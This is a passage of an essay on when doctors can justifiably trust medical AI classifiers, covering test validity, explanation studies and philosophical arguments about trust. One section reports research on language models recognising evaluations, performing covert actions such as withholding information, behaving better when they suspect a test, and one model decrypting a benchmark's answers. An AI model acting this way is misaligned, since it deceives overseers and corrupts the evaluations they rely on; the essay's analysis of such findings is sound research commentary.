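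The calculation assumes that nobody used the trials to choose the classifier. Grote and colleagues stress that developers can use a test set only once if they want this kind of guarantee. Suppose they build 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and independently test each one 3,000 times. The chance that at least one version passes every trial is 1 − 0.9503²⁰, or about 64%. If they publish only that version's result, the evidence will look much stronger than it is. The trials must also be independent. Three thousand photographs of 300 moles provide less evidence than photographs of 3,000 different moles.

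Most importantly, the cases a model is used on must resemble those it was tested on. Grote and colleagues describe several ways this can fail. Background conditions can change, as when new variants of COVID-19 made some of the original symptoms less predictive. A model can alter the situation it predicts, as when an epidemic forecast leads to a lockdown. A model may also have learned a shortcut that doesn't work elsewhere, such as relying on marks in the margin of a medical image. Or someone may deliberately make changes to an image that people can't see but that cause serious errors.

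Even a small gap in the tests can matter a great deal. Suppose the trials included no patients from a group that makes up 2% of the people who will use the classifier, and it fails on 30% of them. If it fails on 0.1% of everyone else, its overall failure rate is:

0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.007

That is about 0.7%, seven times the bound from the trials, and more trials on the same kinds of patient would not reveal it. The bound therefore supports a claim about Durán's propensity only for the range of cases the trials represent.

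### Models that recognise tests

Tests can also fail to resemble use because language models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that its user would want. On 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

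But the models often mentioned in their chains of thought that they might be in an evaluation. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

In the 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, against 0.92 for a group of people. This shows that the model can recognise tests when asked, but not that it uses this ability to change its behaviour. According to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit. When researchers suppressed internal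 representations connected with this suspicion, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases.

By February 2026, models' ability to recognise tests had become a practical obstacle to evaluating them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that Apollo had tested an early version of the model and found no significant evidence of serious misalignment. However, the model's output so often stated that it was being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment. The next month, Anthropic described two cases in which the same model, on the web-search benchmark BrowseComp, guessed that it was being tested, identified the benchmark, and decrypted the answers. Recognising a test can therefore raise a model's score for ability as well as for good behaviour.

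Suppose a language model passes 3,000 safety tests but recognises 2,700 of them as tests. Only the other 300 show how it behaves when it thinks its actions are real, so the upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use rises from about 0.1% to about 1%. Testers also can't identify the 300 with confidence, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

Behavioural indicators are still useful, since a failed test reveals a fault. Testers can also disguise their tests and watch the model in ordinary use. Or they can suppress the internal signs that the model recognises a test, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and see whether its behaviour changes. Durán's list of indicators is open-ended, so he could add this last method to it. But the method works only if researchers have correctly identified what the suppressed representations do, so trust in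 the model would then rest partly on evidence from inside the algorithm.

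## Whether explanations make people trust the right outputs

Researchers' findings about the inside of a model usually reach a doctor as an explanation on a screen, such as a heatmap over an image of a mole. Even an accurate explanation helps her patients only if it helps her decide which of the model's labels to accept.

### Well-placed reliance

A person's reliance on a system is well placed when she accepts its correct outputs and rejects its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. Suppose a classifier labels each of 100 moles "melanoma" or "benign" and gets 80 right. A doctor reviews these labels without explanations, then reviews a similar set of 100 with explanations. Each cell of the table gives her count without explanations, followed by her count with them.

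| | Doctor accepts the label | Doctor rejects the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label is correct | 60, then 70 | 20, then 10 |
| Label is wrong | 10, then 20 | 10, then 0 |

Explanations raise her acceptance from 70 labels to 90, but she ends up with 70 correct diagnoses either way. Without explanations, she accepts 60 correct labels and overrules 10 wrong ones. With them, she accepts 70 correct labels but overrules none of the wrong ones. A developer could still advertise the higher acceptance as a large increase in trust.

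Let *r* be the proportion of labels that are correct, *a* the proportion of correct labels she accepts, and *b* the proportion of wrong labels she accepts. With only two possible labels, rejecting a wrong one gives the right answer, so:

her accuracy = *ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)

If explanations change *a* by Δ*a* and *b* by Δ*b*, her accuracy changes by *r*Δ*a* − (1 − *r*)Δ*b*. In the table, that is 0.8 × 0.125 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0. If the classifier were right 95% of the time, the same changes would raise her accuracy by about 9 percentage points, though she would still catch no mistakes. People in an experiment with a mostly correct model can therefore make better decisions when the explanations have only made them more willing to accept any output. To find out whether people rely on the right outputs, researchers have to include enough wrong ones and count them separately.

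### A model biased on purpose

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians trust the right outputs in a 2023 *JAMA* study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six of the cases came with AI predictions, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024).

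The explanations were heatmaps over the chest X-ray. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave any patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density common at that age. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the clinicians' accuracy was about 73% without AI. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

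| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The last figure comes from the *JAMA* article, which reports that the difference between the two groups shown the biased model was not statistically significant. The heatmaps showed the fault, but they neither prevented the clinicians from being misled nor misled them further.

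In the experiment on huskies and wolves, by contrast, most students stopped trusting the bad classifier once they saw the snow highlighted. The difference may be due to the task, since the students had to judge the classifier and the clinicians had to judge a patient. A student who sees snow highlighted in many pictures can spot the pattern, but a clinician who sees one X-ray with a coloured patch over the ribs may reasonably suppose that the model found something in the lung behind them. Jabbour made the related comment that clinicians have to understand both an explanation and what it communicates.

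The clinicians were answering a survey, and some might have been more careful with a real patient. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* studied 19 intensive-care doctors in a more realistic setting. They treated simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a room with a mannequin and an experimenter playing the nurse. An AI system then recommended doses, some of them unsafe. The doctors looked longer at the unsafe recommendations than at the safe ones, which suggests they noticed a problem, but they did not look noticeably longer at the explanations beside them.

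### A model with nothing hidden

These results might be due to the heatmaps, which often have low fidelity. That explanation doesn't apply to an earlier set of experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which used a model simple enough to show in full on the screen.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Most had help from a linear model, which multiplied either two or eight facts about each apartment by fixed amounts and added up the results. Some of these participants saw the formula, including the $350,000 it added for every bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. Another group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment.

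The participants practiced on ten apartments, learning the real price of each, and then went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other, which the researchers had invented, had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced both far too high because it did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

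People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they did understand it. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula stayed nearer to the model's inflated price than people who didn't, even though the formula in front of them showed the cause of the mistake, $350,000 per bathroom. The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused the first group, and got the same result.

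Two more experiments suggest why. In one, participants priced every apartment before they heard about any model. Those who then saw a formula corrected its mistakes better than people had in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and seeing the formula put them at almost no disadvantage. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues infer that the formula gave people so much information that they failed to notice the apartment was unusual.

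The participants were not estate agents and faced no penalty for a bad estimate. The experiments still matter for the argument about transparency because they involve no explainer, so the regress never starts. The model was fully transparent to the participants, but this did not improve their reliance on it.

### Newer trials, and explanations in words

Both studies came before people commonly used language models for advice, and neither tested explanations written in sentences. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested such explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), where 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. People relied on the model's answer more when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong, which is the same pattern as in the table of moles.

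Doctors are susceptible to fluent advice too. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six cases along with a language model's recommendations. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, though everyone had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Doctors who can read a model's reasoning, and have learned that it makes mistakes, will therefore still miss many of them. Because every recommendation included reasoning, the trial can't show how much the reasoning contributed to the lower scores.

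The results for images are a little better. Tirtha Chanda and colleagues have run two studies on the mole doctor's problem, using a system that names the features dermatologists look for and marks where they are. In the first, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), 116 clinicians became more accurate with AI support. Adding explanations raised their confidence and trust but did not significantly raise their accuracy. In a 2025 follow-up that tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists, explanations raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the same kind of AI support without them.

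*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. The surgeons always went through the conditions in that order, so some of the first gain may come from a second look at the scan. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias. One of the eight, with 118 participants, found that people understood a model better and trusted it more when they saw how an image would have to change to get a different label. But the participants weren't medical experts, and a higher trust rating could come from either row of the table.

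A broader meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, supports the same conclusion. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

### Explanations that a user can check

Some explanations have helped people judge which outputs to rely on, and these tend to give the reader something to test the answer against. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied links to sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

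*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, reports five studies with 731 participants on how the effort of checking an AI system's answer affects over-reliance. People had to find the exit from a maze, and an AI system suggested one. When the maze was hard, showing the suggested route reduced over-reliance. Checking whether a drawn line crosses a wall takes much less effort than solving a hard maze. On easy mazes, where people could find the exit themselves about as quickly as they could check the route, showing it made little difference.

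Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that an explanation improves decisions only so far as it lets a person verify that the output is right, and that most explanations don't. A clinician looking at a heatmap over an X-ray can confirm that the highlighted patch is over the ribs, but this doesn't tell her whether the patient has pneumonia.

An explanation of a mole label that reads "ragged border, here" is easier to use because the doctor can check whether the border is ragged and knows how much that matters. This may be why Chanda's explanations eventually helped, although the gain was small and the first study didn't find one. But a ragged border is a reason to suspect melanoma whether or not the classifier used it, so a second program that looked for sound medical reasons after the classifier had chosen a label could help her just as much.

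An explanation's fidelity therefore doesn't determine whether it is useful. The apartment formula had perfect fidelity but did not help people find the model's mistakes, while a reason with no fidelity could help a doctor notice a wrong label. Such a reason could also mislead her, since a harmless mole may have a ragged border, and a program that looks only for supporting reasons will point to it. An auditor needs fidelity more than a doctor does, because a plausible medical reason won't help her find out whether a classifier depends on hairs or rulers in the photographs.

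### From belief to action

Suppose the doctor's reliance is well placed and she is justified in believing the label. Durán and Jongsma hold that this belief is necessary but not sufficient for acting on the label. It is uncontroversial that the belief is not sufficient, but the claim that it is necessary is less certain than it seems.

Take the classifier whose "melanoma" labels were correct only 8.3% of the time because melanoma is rare. The doctor isn't justified in believing that her patient has melanoma. She should probably still order a biopsy. Let *p* be the probability of melanoma, *B* the benefit of catching one early, and *C* the harm of a needless biopsy. A biopsy is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means:

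*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If *B* is 49 times *C*, the threshold is 2%, which 8.3% far exceeds. So a doctor can be justified in acting on a label that she isn't justified in believing. Durán and Jongsma could answer that she still needs a justified belief that the risk is about 8%. This is right, and it makes reliability figures more important to her than any yes-or-no verdict about trust. The values of *B* and *C* depend on the patient. For a frail man of ninety, the benefit *B* may be far smaller, and she couldn't work out its value from any amount of evidence about the classifier.

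Replying to Durán and Jongsma in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues accept the distinction between justified belief and justified action but doubt that medicine keeps the two apart. A program that seems only to diagnose may be built on a view of what counts as a normal body. One that recommends chemotherapy may reflect judgments about how much pain an extra year of life is worth. If doctor and patient can't examine the basis of the recommendation, they can't tell whether it fits the patient's values, which threatens informed consent.

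The worry is sound, but it calls for a particular kind of transparency. Suppose the developers trained the program to maximise five-year survival. A patient who cares more about eating with his family than about living longer needs to know that. He can learn it from a sentence in the documentation, whereas a complete map of the network's features might never make it clear. Explainers and interpretability research are more useful when nobody openly chose the program's values, for instance when it learned them from doctors' past decisions.

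Véliz and colleagues also raise automation complacency, the tendency to overestimate how reliable a decision aid is. They wondered whether transparency might offer some protection, since a clinician who can retrace a recommendation is easier to hold accountable for following it, but they called this an empirical question. Most experiments since then have not found this protection, and in the one with the apartment formula, which Véliz and colleagues don't discuss, transparency made complacency worse. None of the experiments held anyone accountable, however, so that part of their suggestion is still untested.

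Their last concern is that a program can become less reliable over time. They imagine one that learns to predict serious cancer in patients from a district with a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the risk falls, but the program may still lead to unnecessary operations on people from that district. This overtreatment is hard to detect, because a patient who recovers after having a harmless tumour removed seems to have been treated successfully. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials could reveal it, and that Durán and Jongsma's indicators could not. That is a little unfair to the indicators, which can include trials and continued monitoring. But a belief about a program can stop being justified even if the program hasn't changed, and doctors who keep acting on that belief won't be able to tell from their patients' outcomes.

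### Trusting what nobody can explain

Philosophers have argued more directly about whether a good track record is enough for trust. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, accepts that some kinds of trust require an explanation, but argues that none of them is appropriate for AI. He concludes that explainability isn't necessary for any trust in AI that matters.

Baron explained the argument further in a radio interview, Philosopher's Zone's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025). If you trust a friend to look after your cat, you expect her to do it out of goodwill or a sense of obligation, so you need some understanding of why she acts as she does. He thinks it is a mistake to trust current AI systems in this way, because they don't have minds capable of goodwill. More moderate kinds of trust are still possible. One is relying on something without constantly questioning it. Another,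 which Durán and Pozzi attribute to Philip Nickel, is giving a system discretion to decide for you and expecting it to work as its makers said it would.

Baron says evidence that a system works well is enough for the moderate kinds of trust. He imagines finding an alien device in a field that turns out to be very good at suggesting recipes you like. No one can explain how it works, even in principle, but after enough good suggestions it seems fine to rely on it. He grants that an explanation would make reliance easier, but denies that one is required.

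Ning Fan replied to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025). According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Fan holds that we cannot appropriately trust these systems because they are opaque. Robertson sides with Baron, whose case he considers stronger than Fan allows. He reads Baron as claiming only that we can appropriately trust an unexplainable system "given a sound inductive basis".

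A year of good recipes is a sound basis for expecting another one tomorrow, but a poor one for letting the device choose wild mushrooms. Since nobody knows how the device works, nobody can say how different a request has to be before its record stops being good evidence. Duede raised this difficulty with his thermometer, and it is probably the best ground for a view like Fan's. But it supports only the narrower conclusion that trust in an opaque system should stay close to the cases on which people have tested it. A mole classifier with good trials on similar patients meets that condition. Where the inductive basis is missing, as with a language model that recognises its tests, Baron's own premise does not justify trust.

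The unquestioning attitude is the more awkward problem for Baron. A doctor who never questions a classifier accepts its wrong labels along with the right ones, which is over-reliance by definition, but this can still be her best policy. The doctor in the table of moles got 70 diagnoses right by using her judgment and would have got 80 right by accepting every label. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants would also have priced ordinary apartments better by copying the model. Overruling a system improves accuracy only if a person corrects more mistakes than she introduces, and the experiments suggest that people often don't.

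With Jabbour's biased model, the same policy would have been disastrous, and clinicians couldn't reliably tell from their screens which model they had. A hospital that lets its doctors stop questioning a classifier therefore needs someone else to question it, who can compare thousands of labels with biopsies and notice that the errors fall on patients over 80.
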